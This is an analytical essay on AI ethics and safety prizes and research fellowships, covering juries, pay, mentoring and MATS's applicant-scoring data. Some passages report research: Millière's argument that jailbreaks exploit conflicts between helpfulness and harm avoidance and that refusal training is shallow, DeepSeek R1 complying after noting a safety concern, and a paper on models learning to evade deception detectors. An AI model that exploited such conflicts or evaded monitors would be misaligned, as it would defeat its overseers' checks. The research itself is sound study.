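Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches Beruniy Prize to promote ethical AI innovation* lists the first laureates. Virgílio Almeida won for work on ethical AI and the democratic governance of digital technology. Susan Perry, a human rights expert, and Claudia Roda, a computer scientist, won jointly for work on AI ethics centred on young people. The third prize went to an institute at Tsinghua University that works on international AI governance. Almeida was already an established scientist and had belonged to the science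 academy TWAS since 2010, according to its article *Brazilian Virgílio Almeida receives UNESCO-Uzbekistan AI Ethics Prize*. Phyllis Magrab, a UNESCO Chair, nominated Perry and Roda, according to the American University of Paris. The rules allow this, but it suggests that candidates may depend heavily on knowing someone with the right to nominate.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) opens its AI for Humanity award to a wider range of nominators. Under its rules for the 2024 round, nominators need no technical knowledge of AI, but they must write up to 1,000 words on the candidate's merits and find three to eight people to endorse the nomination. The winner gets $25,000 from the company Squirrel Ai Learning, whose employees may not nominate or endorse anyone. Committee members must disclose any close ties they have had to a candidate in the past four years,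 and they normally leave the discussion of that candidate. The committee does not tell nominators why a nomination failed.

AAAI advises anyone considering a nomination for its *AI for Humanity Award* to wait if the work is promising but has had limited impact so far. Waiting makes a mistaken choice less likely, but winners then tend to receive the money when they need it least. Because the award is for the benefits of AI, most winners have been honoured for useful applications, such as matching organ donors with patients. Stuart Russell won in 2025 partly for "leadership in creating the field of AI safety". AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 award winners* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, was honoured for helping communities debate and shape how AI is used.

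The Future of Life Award is meant for people whose achievements have received too little recognition. The Future of Life Institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) names that year's recipients as James H. Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro. The institute credited them with laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety, so a single award covered both communities. The award's criterion is harder to apply than AAAI's because selectors must judge how much recognition somebody deserved as well as what they achieved.

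### Making room for junior researchers

The American Philosophical Association (APA) gives separate prizes to early-career and established researchers, so newcomers aren't compared with famous professors. Each year, one researcher from each group receives $10,000 from Schmidt Sciences for philosophical work on AI, according to the APA's *APA announces new AI2050 Prizes* (2024). Philosophers choose the winners, but the funder sets the themes, since the work must address one of the "Hard Problems" of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme. Any APA member is eligible and can self-nominate, according to *APA*, Grantable's listing of the prize's terms.

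The American Philosophical Association's *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners* (2025) lists Mathias Risse of Harvard as the winner in the established category, for work on moral status and political membership. Raphaël Millière of Oxford won the early-career prize for a paper on why people can still prompt chatbots to misbehave.

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) points out that these norms conflict when somebody asks for help with something dangerous. He argues that most attacks on a model's safeguards exploit such a conflict by making helpfulness seem more pressing than the risk of harm.

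Millière blames the way developers train these models. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Millière calls the result "shallow" for two reasons. The training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and only makes it harder to reach, so a small amount of further training can expose it again. It also teaches the model responses to particular kinds of prompts, so its refusals carry over to similar requests but not reliably to unfamiliar ones. Companies therefore have to block each new attack after someone discovers it.

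A person who receives an urgent plea from a fraudster may also feel an impulse to help, but can stop and consider whether the emergency, if real, justifies the request. Millière draws on moral psychology to argue that this ability makes people generally more resistant to manipulation. The difference is one of degree, since many people do fall for fraud.

Millière concludes that real deliberation requires more than the reasoning newer models write out before they answer, though that reasoning looks a lot like deliberation. In Millière's tests, one such model, DeepSeek's R1, sometimes noted a safety concern and then complied anyway. In other cases, its written reasoning contained the harmful material that its final answer withheld. To deliberate in Millière's sense, a model would have to notice a conflict between norms even in an unfamiliar situation, judge how much each norm matters there,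 settle the conflict on principle and then act on its conclusion.

Some researchers want to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Millière objects that the same knowledge is useful to honest users and that a model often needs it to recognise a dangerous request. Millière would instead train models to reason about norms, and cites OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to consult safety rules in its reasoning. Early results showed fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals.

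Those results support the remedy, but they also make the problem look less fundamental, because they came from a modified version of existing training methods. The tests on R1 are weak evidence about later models. The conceptual point is stronger, since a model can learn to refuse certain requests without being able to weigh the reasons for refusing.

The APA's selectors praised the paper's "detailed knowledge about language model training" and its treatment of ethical questions, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*. Millière also holds an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences. Two programmes with the same funder and themes can easily end up rewarding the same people, though this overlap is not evidence of favouritism.

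The Trevisan Prize, named after the computer scientist Luca Trevisan, goes to people at an even earlier stage. Bachelor's, master's and doctoral students can win it for AI research that could benefit society. The 2025 committee consisted of three computer scientists from Harvard and Bocconi, a representative of an LGBTI+ leaders' group and Trevisan's husband, according to Bocconi University's *Trevisan prize for Students "AI for Good"*. Satchit Sivakumar won for mathematical work connecting privacy with the replicability of results, and Francielle Vargas for methods that make automated fact-checking and hate-speech detection fairer and easier to explain.

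### How conferences pick their best papers

A conference jury doesn't need outside nominators because reviewers have already scored every paper, but it has many papers to consider. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full submissions, up from 812. Its 2025 committee gave just three best-paper awards and three honourable mentions.

Two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, published detailed accounts of their 2026 choices. ICLR started with 36 papers that had very high review scores or a recommendation from the area chair who oversaw their review. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that each of the 12 committee members took three papers, consulted specialists and usually advanced one or none. This eliminated 31 papers, each on one member's informed decision, and left five for the whole committee to read and vote on. The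 programme chairs honoured three of those five.

In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe how ICML's programme chairs cut 53 candidates from all eight subject areas to 22, considering topic diversity as well as quality. Two members of an 11-member committee then read each paper, and the whole committee discussed it. There was no quota on awards, and the committee honoured seven papers. ICML used a simpler process to choose its best position papers, which argue for a view about the field. Area chairs nominated papers, and the track's two chairs read them independently and produced nearly identical rankings.

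ICML hid the authors' names from its main committee. A member of ICLR's committee suggested doing the same, but the committee thought it would be hard to enforce, partly because the conference had already announced its accepted papers. Hiding names matters most to unknown authors, who otherwise compete against better-known authors' reputations as well as their papers.

### Which work the juries honoured

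The table below gives each winner one of four codes. Work is *philosophical* if its main claim is about a concept or value and rests mostly on argument. It is *policy* work if it concerns a specific law or the work of governments and international bodies. The remaining winners are *technical safety* if their main contribution is a finding or method about the model or algorithm itself, and *sociotechnical* if it concerns how AI systems affect or depend on particular people and organisations. For general conferences and general AI awards, the table includes only work that aims to reduce harm from AI. It omits the Future of Life Award because one citation covers all three recipients.

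The sample is uneven, with two years of FAccT awards, one year each of AIES and ICML awards, and none from NeurIPS. It includes only three of the 2024 FAccT winners. ICLR has no entry because none of its three honoured papers in 2026 was about safety or ethics. The FAccT winners come from FAccT's *List of accepted papers*, Microsoft and FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* (2025), and the AIES winners from AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AIES2025 best paper award winners* (2025).

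| Award | Winner | Code |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2024 | *Algorithmic Pluralism*, on equal opportunity | Philosophical |
| FAccT 2024 | *Auditing Work*, on New York City's bias audits | Policy |
| FAccT 2024 | *Akal Badi ya Bias*, on gender bias in Hindi language technology | Sociotechnical |
| FAccT 2025 | *"You Cannot Sound Like GPT"*, on language discrimination in publishing | Sociotechnical |
| FAccT 2025 | Evaluation of Meta's efforts against discrimination in advertising | Sociotechnical |
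| FAccT 2025 | Framework for testing chatbots across dialects | Sociotechnical |
| FAccT 2025, honourable mention | *Auditing the Audits*, on New York City's bias audits | Policy |
| FAccT 2025, honourable mention | *WEIRD Audits?*, on gaps in audits of online platforms | Sociotechnical |
| FAccT 2025, honourable mention | *The World Wide Recipe*, on collecting data with communities | Sociotechnical |
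| AIES 2025 | *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things* | Philosophical |
| AIES 2025 | *When in Doubt, Cascade*, on detecting harmful output | Technical safety |
| AIES 2025 | *Measuring What Matters*, on how ethics measures relate to harms | Sociotechnical |
| AIES 2025 | *Govern with, Not For*, on speech data from people who stutter | Sociotechnical |
| ICML 2026, position paper | *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* | Sociotechnical (borderline) |
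| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *The Obfuscation Atlas*, on training models against lie detectors | Technical safety |
| ICML 2026, position paper, honourable mention | Deepfake research and non-consensual intimate imagery | Sociotechnical |
| Beruniy Prize 2025 | Virgílio Almeida | Policy |
| Beruniy Prize 2025 | Susan Perry and Claudia Roda | Sociotechnical |
| Beruniy Prize 2025 | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Policy |
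| APA 2025, early career | Raphaël Millière | Philosophical |
| APA 2025, established | Mathias Risse | Philosophical |
| AAAI 2025 | Stuart Russell | Technical safety |
| AAAI 2026 | Shakir Mohamed | Sociotechnical |
| Trevisan Prize 2025 | Satchit Sivakumar | Technical safety |
| Trevisan Prize 2025 | Francielle Vargas | Technical safety |

The ICML paper on censorship could plausibly have any of the four codes. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that people in power can misuse the methods researchers develop to align AI with human values. The methods are technical, but they argue for a position, and their worry is about authorities. However, the paper isn't about a specific law, and it rests on more than conceptual argument, since Agarwal and colleagues praised its real-world evidence. It counts as sociotechnical because its main claim is about what people in power might do with the methods.

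Of the 25 entries, 12 are sociotechnical work, five are technical safety, four are philosophical work and four are policy work. Only one of the 13 FAccT and AIES papers is about technical safety. FAccT honoured studies of New York City's bias audits two years in a row, and two of its three best papers in 2025 were about how AI affects people who use language differently. An AIES best paper in 2026 was also about dialect bias.

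The machine learning conferences gave few of their main awards to work on safety or ethics. At ICML, one of the seven honoured main-track papers qualifies, as do both honoured position papers. The main-track paper examines training a model against a detector that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, which may teach the model to evade the detector instead of making it honest. None of ICLR's winners qualifies, though a looser rule could include one that showed language models become less reliable over long conversations.

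Each jury mostly honours the kind of work its organisation exists to promote. FAccT, for example, invites work from law, the social sciences and the humanities as well as computer science. If two thirds of its accepted papers were sociotechnical, six sociotechnical winners out of nine would be no evidence that the jury preferred such work. To detect a preference, we would need to classify the papers that did not win as well.

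Seven awards are also too few to estimate what share of the best work at ICML concerns safety. If each award were an independent draw, exactly one would go to a safety paper about 26% of the time with a true share of 5%, and about 13% of the time with a true share of 40%. We can't distinguish between these shares from a single year's result, and a different committee might have chosen other papers. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their process was subjective and that some of the best research is controversial among experts.

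### What an award is worth to the winner

The APA gives its early-career and established winners the same $10,000, but the award probably matters more to the junior one. An established professor already has a long record, and one more honour adds little to it. A hiring committee considering someone with four papers learns more from a jury's decision that one of them was outstanding. Senior winners may help their subject more than themselves by drawing attention to it. Studies of other sciences have found that topics tend to grow after a prize.

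Awards can also lead to further awards. Selection for "AI's 10 to Watch", a magazine's honour for early-career researchers, takes into account the honours nominees have received since their doctorates, according to the IEEE Computer Society. The biography of one winner, Simon S. Du, in the IEEE Computer Society's *2024 Recipients of AI's 10 to Watch* (2025), lists a Sloan fellowship, an AI2050 fellowship and awards from Samsung, Intel and Nvidia, among others. An early prize could therefore benefit a researcher far more than the money alone, though a researcher could also collect such a list because each award rewards the same strengths.

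"Early career" covers a wide range, too. Millière is an associate professor at Oxford, while Sivakumar was still a doctoral student. Best-paper awards are open to newcomers because they require no long record, but co-authors share the credit. *The World Wide Recipe* has 14 authors, and a later employer can't tell from the award who had the idea or did most of the work. An award for a dissertation or a named student's work, like the Trevisan Prize, makes individual contributions clearer. A funder who wants to help unknown researchers could hide candidates' names where possible and tell the jury to ignore their earlier honours.

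## Setting the terms of a fellowship

An award jury only has to choose recipients well, but the designers of a fellowship must also decide how fellows will live and work for months or years, including what they earn and whose research question they study. These decisions depend on one another. Fellows who stay for nine weeks have little time to find their own research question, and few engineers will come if the fellowship pays a third of an engineer's salary.

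### Length and pay

Most mentored fellowships last between nine weeks and five months. MATS set its summer 2026 programme at 12 weeks and its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year, at 10. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week programme in London. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) scheduled its first fellowship to run for 11 weeks from September 2026.

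The company programmes are longer. Anthropic takes fellows for four months, and OpenAI planned a 21-week pilot, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which lasts five months according to bruce's forum post *astra fellowship apply by may 3rd*.

The table converts monthly pay to weekly pay at 52 weeks to 12 months.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay per week | Total pay | Computing budget |
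|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250, plus housing | $15,000 | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $1,150, plus housing | about $11,500 | $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 | about $67,000 | about $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI | 21 weeks | $3,850 | about $81,000 | up to $15,000 a month |
| Astra | 5 months | about $1,940 | $42,000 | about $15,000 a month, for empirical research |
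| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £667, or £889 for senior fellows | £6,000 or £8,000 | provided |
| Singapore | 11 weeks | about S$1,150, plus housing | about S$12,700 | up to US$30,000 per project |

OpenAI's announcement promises a stipend without giving the amount. The figures here come from Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine. They deserve a little caution, because Exame also reports that Anthropic pays fellows $15,000 a month, apparently mistaking Anthropic's computing budget for its stipend. But the figures match what Anthropic offered its May and July 2026 cohorts, which is to be expected because the two companies compete for the same candidates.

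Over a full year, $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000, and the MATS summer stipend to $65,000. The gap in living standards is smaller, since MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. In London, Anthropic pays £2,310 a week. GovAI pays £12,000 for 12 weeks, or £1,000 a week, according to Opportunities Corners' *GovAI Winter Fellowship 2027 in London, UK (Fully Funded)*. Pivotal pays £667 a week, and fellows from outside London get another £2,000 towards housing, or £222 a week. The housing money might cover a room in a shared flat but not a family's rent.

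An engineer earning $150,000 a year would give up about $34,600 in salary over twelve weeks. The MATS stipend would leave the engineer $19,600 short, less the value of the free room and meals. Four months at Anthropic would leave the same person about $17,000 ahead, before housing costs. Anthropic also offers benefits that vary by country, which could matter a lot to an American giving up an employer's health insurance.

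A new graduate with no dependants can live comfortably on any of the fellowships that include housing, and may save money. A parent with a mortgage elsewhere gains much less from a free room in Berkeley. That parent could realistically take a low-paying fellowship only with savings or a partner's income, and may worry more about the weeks of unpaid job-hunting afterwards than about the fellowship itself. Organisers who want experienced people could pay them more, as Pivotal does for senior fellows, though an extra £222 a week probably won't persuade many to leave a good job.

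Short notice excludes people too. Pivotal planned to tell applicants by 22 May whether they had a place in a fellowship starting on 29 June, just over five weeks later. OpenAI allowed about seven weeks between its last decisions and the first day of its fellowship. Someone whose contract requires three months' notice would have trouble accepting either offer, whatever it paid. Funders could make decisions earlier at very little cost.

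### Place and permission to work

Most programmes want fellows in the same building, where they can help one another and meet other researchers. SASH requires fellows to move to Singapore for the duration. OpenAI offers desks at Constellation but lets fellows work remotely, and MATS considers remote work for exceptional candidates. These exceptions matter most to carers and to people who can't get a visa.

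A programme's location also determines who may legally take part. GovAI's fellowship in Washington pays $21,000 for 12 weeks but is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. In London, GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says applicants must stay in the country where they apply while the authorities process the visa. GovAI also offers there to make adjustments for exceptional senior candidates who can't meet the usual conditions.

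Exame reports that OpenAI initially limited its pilot to people with certain American student and exchange visas that allow work, but invited others to explain their situation. MATS helps its fellows obtain exchange visas, and about half of them come from abroad. A funder who wants an international cohort therefore needs an immigration lawyer in addition to money for stipends.

### What the computing money buys

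Fellows in the autumn MATS cohort received a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Per week, the computing budget was almost double what it had been in the summer, while the stipend was about 8% lower.

Fellows spend their computing budgets on renting processors or using companies' models over the internet. Someone who trains and tests dozens of versions of a model can use up $15,000 in a month, whereas someone comparing AI laws may need almost nothing. Constellation offers its computing budget only to fellows doing empirical research. SASH sets a limit for each project, which makes sense because its fellows do joint research with their mentors and an experiment costs the same however many people run it.

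Fellows at a company don't get an employee's access to its systems. OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public models but no internal access. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and services that anybody can buy. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of their work, and the companies don't have to show unreleased models to people who will leave in a few months. But fellows can't easily study how a company trains its newest systems, where their help may be most useful. A university researcher with the same budget could run many of the same experiments, so the company mainly adds its mentors' time and judgement.

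### Joining a mentor's project or bringing one's own

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. In one project, fellows had a teacher model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on those numbers. The student came to favour owls too, but only if both models shared a base model. This kind of question suits a four-month fellowship because fellows can run the experiment on existing models and soon see whether the effect exists.

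Newcomers often don't know which questions are still open or which are too big to finish, but a mentor does, and may already have code, data and a partial answer. A Pivotal fellow who spent three weeks looking for a topic would use up a third of the fellowship. Mentors also benefit from helping, because the work advances their own research. Häberli and colleagues report that a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than a fellow's overall background.

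By contrast, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lets fellows choose their own project under a supervisor. ERA, in Cambridge, likewise offers fellows a mentor for their own research agenda and £10,000 for ten weeks. This freedom suits people with expertise that no mentor has, such as a lawyer who knows how regulators have handled other dangerous products. It also gives fellows practice at choosing questions, which they will need to lead research later.

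According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some of that winter's fellows took up subjects entirely new to them and others extended earlier work. The second group might well have finished their projects without GovAI, so it is harder to show that the fellowship made a difference to them. The same doubt arises when a fellow joins a mentor's project, because the mentor might have done the work anyway, only later or with somebody else.

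Letting the fellow choose from several mentors' ideas, as Anthropic does, is a sensible compromise for a short programme. It saves weeks of searching for a project and still gives the fellow some choice. But it is hard to tell from existing programmes which design produces better researchers, because the programmes also differ in pay, subject and the people they attract. A programme with enough mentors could find out by offering both kinds of project to similar fellows and following them for a few years.

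### Expecting a result

OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic's fellows aim to produce a public output. Pivotal's fellows typically write a paper or policy brief, though blog posts are also common, and they keep ownership of their research. At SASH, the form of the output depends on the project.

A required output gives fellows something to show employers and the funder something to count. It also favours questions that can reliably be answered by the deadline. A fellow who suspects in week six that the original idea was wrong has good reason to carry on and publish a weak version of it. Accepting benchmarks and datasets relieves some of this pressure, because these can be useful even without a striking result. A well-documented negative result could count too, if the funder said so in advance.

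Some programmes don't treat a paper as the natural end point. MATS added a track in autumn 2026 for people who want to start AI safety organisations, and ERA describes itself as a research and entrepreneurship programme. OpenAI's first cohort is scheduled to run for another two months, so it is too early to judge what the programme's requirement has produced.

### Research managers and extensions

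Mentors usually have full-time research jobs elsewhere. A Pivotal fellow meets their mentor once a week, or about nine times over the fellowship. To supplement these meetings, Pivotal assigns each fellow a research manager, who also meets the fellow weekly and helps them narrow their research question, get past obstacles and plan their career. MATS, SASH and ERA also provide research management.

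The manager doesn't need to be an expert on the fellow's subject. If a dataset turns out to be unusable, the manager can help the fellow decide whether to repair it, replace it or narrow the question, so that the next meeting with the mentor is about research rather than logistics. The fellow can also turn to the manager if the mentor is absent or unhelpful. Having managers allows the funder to use excellent researchers as mentors even if they can spare only an hour or two a week.

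Many fellows stay longer than the advertised length of their programme. MATS reports that over 80% of its fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with continued mentoring, a stipend of $7,680 a month and the same $8,000 for computing. A typical fellow in the autumn cohort could therefore expect to spend 8 to 14 months with MATS, compared with the advertised 10 weeks and Anthropic's four months. The higher stipend may be partly for rent, since MATS does not mention housing among the terms of the extension.

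Extensions also account for most of the cost. At the autumn rates, the stipend and computing budget come to about $30,000 per fellow for the first 10 weeks. A six-month extension adds $94,000 and a one-year extension $188,000. If 80% of fellows took the six-month extension, the shortest available, and the rest took none, MATS would spend an average of $75,000 per fellow on extensions, two and a half times the cost of the initial programme.

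Strong projects at Pivotal can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and workspace. Häberli and colleagues call these extensions a substantial part of what Pivotal offers. About 90% of extensions in its most recent cohort were successful. That figure seems to cover the fellows who sought an extension, whereas the MATS figure covers all fellows.

A short first stage lets the funder and the fellow find out whether the arrangement works before either commits to a year. But when more than four in five fellows continue, the first stage filters out few of them, and applicants must still decide whether to leave a job with only 10 weeks guaranteed. Promising six months from the start, with an early exit for fellows who are struggling, might cost only a little more and let people with families afford to accept.

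### Fellowships for public-interest technology

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, funds people who build technology in the public interest as well as people who research it. According to Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations*, "Embedded" fellows are rising technologists who join a civil society organisation and work on a problem their host has identified. Each receives a $75,000 stipend and $25,000 for the project. Mozilla's second track lets established innovators pursue their own work.

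Mozilla makes the same choice between a mentor's project and the fellow's own, but it decides by seniority, and the mentor is a charity instead of a senior researcher. A host that works with tenants or migrants may know of harms from AI that no laboratory has noticed, but it may have nobody on its staff who can judge the fellow's technical work.

For 2027–2028, Mozilla will award 10 fellowships of up to $125,000 each over 12 months, again on embedded and independent tracks, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships program*. The fellows begin in June 2027, and Mozilla wants them to prove their ideas with something that "ships", meaning a product or tool that people can use. A year is long enough to build a first version and test it with its intended users, but probably too short to learn whether they will keep using it after the fellow leaves.

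### Paying for several years

The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, with a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada and a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other expenses. The stipend works out to $769 a week, a fifth of what Anthropic pays. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows, eight of them in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since. The institute also reimburses shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes, a cheap way to help those who can't afford to apply widely.

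The Future of Life Institute gives its postdoctoral fellows $80,000 a year and the same research fund, and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four of them. Applicants must first find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to supporting their research, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*. The university therefore provides the supervision and workspace, which MATS and Pivotal have to arrange themselves. Fellows on both awards choose their own research question, provided it concerns risks on the scale of human extinction.

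One doctoral fellow costs $210,000 over five years, excluding tuition. The same money would cover stipends and computing for nearly eight fellows in the MATS summer programme, who might write several papers before the doctoral student had passed their first exams. But the doctoral student gets time to master a subject, abandon a bad idea and try again. The research question may become outdated during a long fellowship. Students who began in 2022, for example, chose their topics before ChatGPT appeared. They could at least change direction, which is difficult in a nine-week fellowship.

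Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme serves people further along in their careers. Kohlhaas (2026) reports in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that its 28 fellows for 2026 will share up to $16 million over three years. That averages up to $571,000 each, or $190,000 a year. Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered the previous cohort, also of 28, more than $18 million. Early-career fellows probably receive less than the average, since Schmidt Sciences offered those chosen in 2023 up to $300,000 each over two years.

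Of the 21 early-career fellows in AI2050's 2025 cohort, 18 were, or were about to become, assistant professors. Most already had a salary or would soon have one, so the grant is more likely to pay for students, staff and equipment than for living expenses. Fellows can also apply for money to collaborate with one another and for exceptional computing needs. By late 2025, fellows had started 17 collaborations, including an international seminar for philosophers working on the normative side of AI. AI2050 gives established researchers more freedom, but it is not a way into research for someone like the engineer considering MATS.

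The projects are correspondingly slow. According to ELLIS, Francis Bach, a senior fellow at the French institute Inria, plans a method for auditing AI systems from outside. It would assess whether the evidence supports an action, whether the system needs more information or whether it should defer. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon is working on robots that are trained on huge hidden datasets and can behave unpredictably. Bajcsy hopes to help them predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help. Neither project would fit into a summer, because the researchers need to develop new methods before they can test them.

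### Conditions on what fellows do next

Constellation helps Astra fellows find full-time jobs, and Anthropic hires some of its own fellows. The Future of Life Institute tries to keep its fellows out of companies it considers to be racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. To accept either of the institute's awards, a fellow must acknowledge its view that joining such a company is a net negative for humanity, even on a safety team. Fellows who join one within two years of finishing must donate half of their gross pay each month, including shares and bonuses, to a charity that they and the institute agree on.

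The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses it. The pledge makes that job less attractive, but a fellow with an offer of $400,000 would still keep $200,000 before tax, two and a half times the institute's postdoctoral stipend. The donations have no stated end date, so the pledge could become expensive over a long career, but a fellow can avoid it entirely by waiting two years to take such a job.

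A condition like this also changes who applies. Students who already distrust the companies give up nothing by signing, while those who think safety work inside a company is valuable may look for money elsewhere. If few fellows later join the named companies, the pledge may have changed their minds, or it may only have deterred applicants who would have joined. To find out which, the institute would need to know about the people who chose not to apply.

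The Future of Life Institute accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026. Its *Fellowships* describes a pause to reassess the programme's direction and gives no date for reopening. A mentored fellowship can change its terms between one cohort and the next, as MATS did within a few months. A doctoral programme takes longer to change because students who started in 2026 are counting on five years of tuition.

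## Selecting the fellows

A fellowship with attractive terms soon has far more applicants than places. MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application). Organisers rarely publish how they choose fellows, so outsiders can't tell whether they pick the most promising applicants or just the most familiar kind.

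An unusually detailed exception is a set of 31 analyses of how MATS (2026) selected its summer 2026 fellows, with data from four earlier cohorts. The summary page, dated 10 May 2026, has no named author, and MATS does not seem to have acknowledged the work in public. But the work very probably comes from inside the organisation, because it uses individual applicants' scores and mentors' private ratings. According to one part, MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, someone called Sanyu re-ran some of the scoring on old applications. MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a program manager who runs the application process. The analysis also gives the same cohort size, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as MATS's *Summer 2026* page.

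The method notes cite a type of file used to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants first described their background and chose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and the score largely decided who could go on to apply to particular streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants, often with a test or an interview, and ranked those it wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

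| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people who were ranked by a stream but got no offer went on a waiting list. The analysis repeatedly describes the middle cut as the top 600 or so by score, although 804 people got through it. Part of the difference comes from people who advanced for reasons other than their score. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 133 people advanced because the language model recommended them for a particular stream, and 14 because they did very well on a coding test.

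The scoring step removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants, before any stream had reviewed them. About 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though many people chose several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

### How the score treats an outsider

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* sets out the formula for the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose:

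score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance figure is 1.00 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4.

Suppose an invented applicant, Ines, gets 3 for research, 2 for machine learning, 3 for software, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3, which adds 0.805 to her total. Her soft skills add 0.45. What her research adds depends on its subject:

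| Her experience | Research + technical + soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Directly relevant | 1.500 + 0.805 + 0.450 | 2.76 |
| Adjacent | 1.275 + 0.805 + 0.450 | 2.53 |
| Distant | 0.900 + 0.805 + 0.450 | 2.16 |

Empirical applicants who reached the streams had an average score of 2.46, and those rejected at the scoring step averaged 1.78. Ines is comfortably above the first average if she has worked on language models, and between the two if she has spent five years on epidemiology. Being a better epidemiologist wouldn't make up the difference, because even with a perfect 4 for research, her distant experience would leave her at 2.46, well below what someone from the field gets with a 3. She could gain up to 0.6 points by choosing streams closer to her old subject.

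Some discount is reasonable, because a fellow with twelve weeks has little time to learn a new field. The MATS analysis tested other relevance figures, but they barely improved its predictions of whom the streams would rank. This shows only that the streams prefer insiders too, not that outsiders do worse research once they arrive. The streams would also have judged relevance themselves, even without the discount.

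MATS's staff also chose the other weights by judgement, but the exact numbers hardly matter, because giving all five skills equal weight predicts the streams' choices just as well. When the analyst fitted the weights to the data, research got 57%, mathematics 23% and machine learning zero, which is surprising for a programme that trains people to experiment on machine learning models. That estimate comes from only 65 ranked applicants, all of whom had already passed the first cut, so it doesn't show that machine learning skill is useless.

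### Whether mentors want the people the score favours

A common way to judge such a score is by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream picked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream picked. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score has an AUC of 0.82 over the whole empirical pool of 1,683 people. Much of that is automatic, because the score determined whom the streams saw, and a stream can't pick somebody it never sees. If the language model had assigned scores at random, nearly everyone the streams picked would still have had a high one.

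Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68. The score therefore gives some information about what mentors want, but it ranks the wrong person higher about one time in three.

The results by score band suggest where it helps most. Virtually all of the top fifth of empirical applicants reached the streams, which ranked 29% of them. In the next fifth, 58% reached the streams, which ranked about one in seven of those. In the middle fifth, 31% did, and the streams still ranked about one in ten of those. Some of this last group came by the side routes, so they were not typical of their band. Still, mentors found people they wanted in a band where more than two thirds of applicants never reached the streams.

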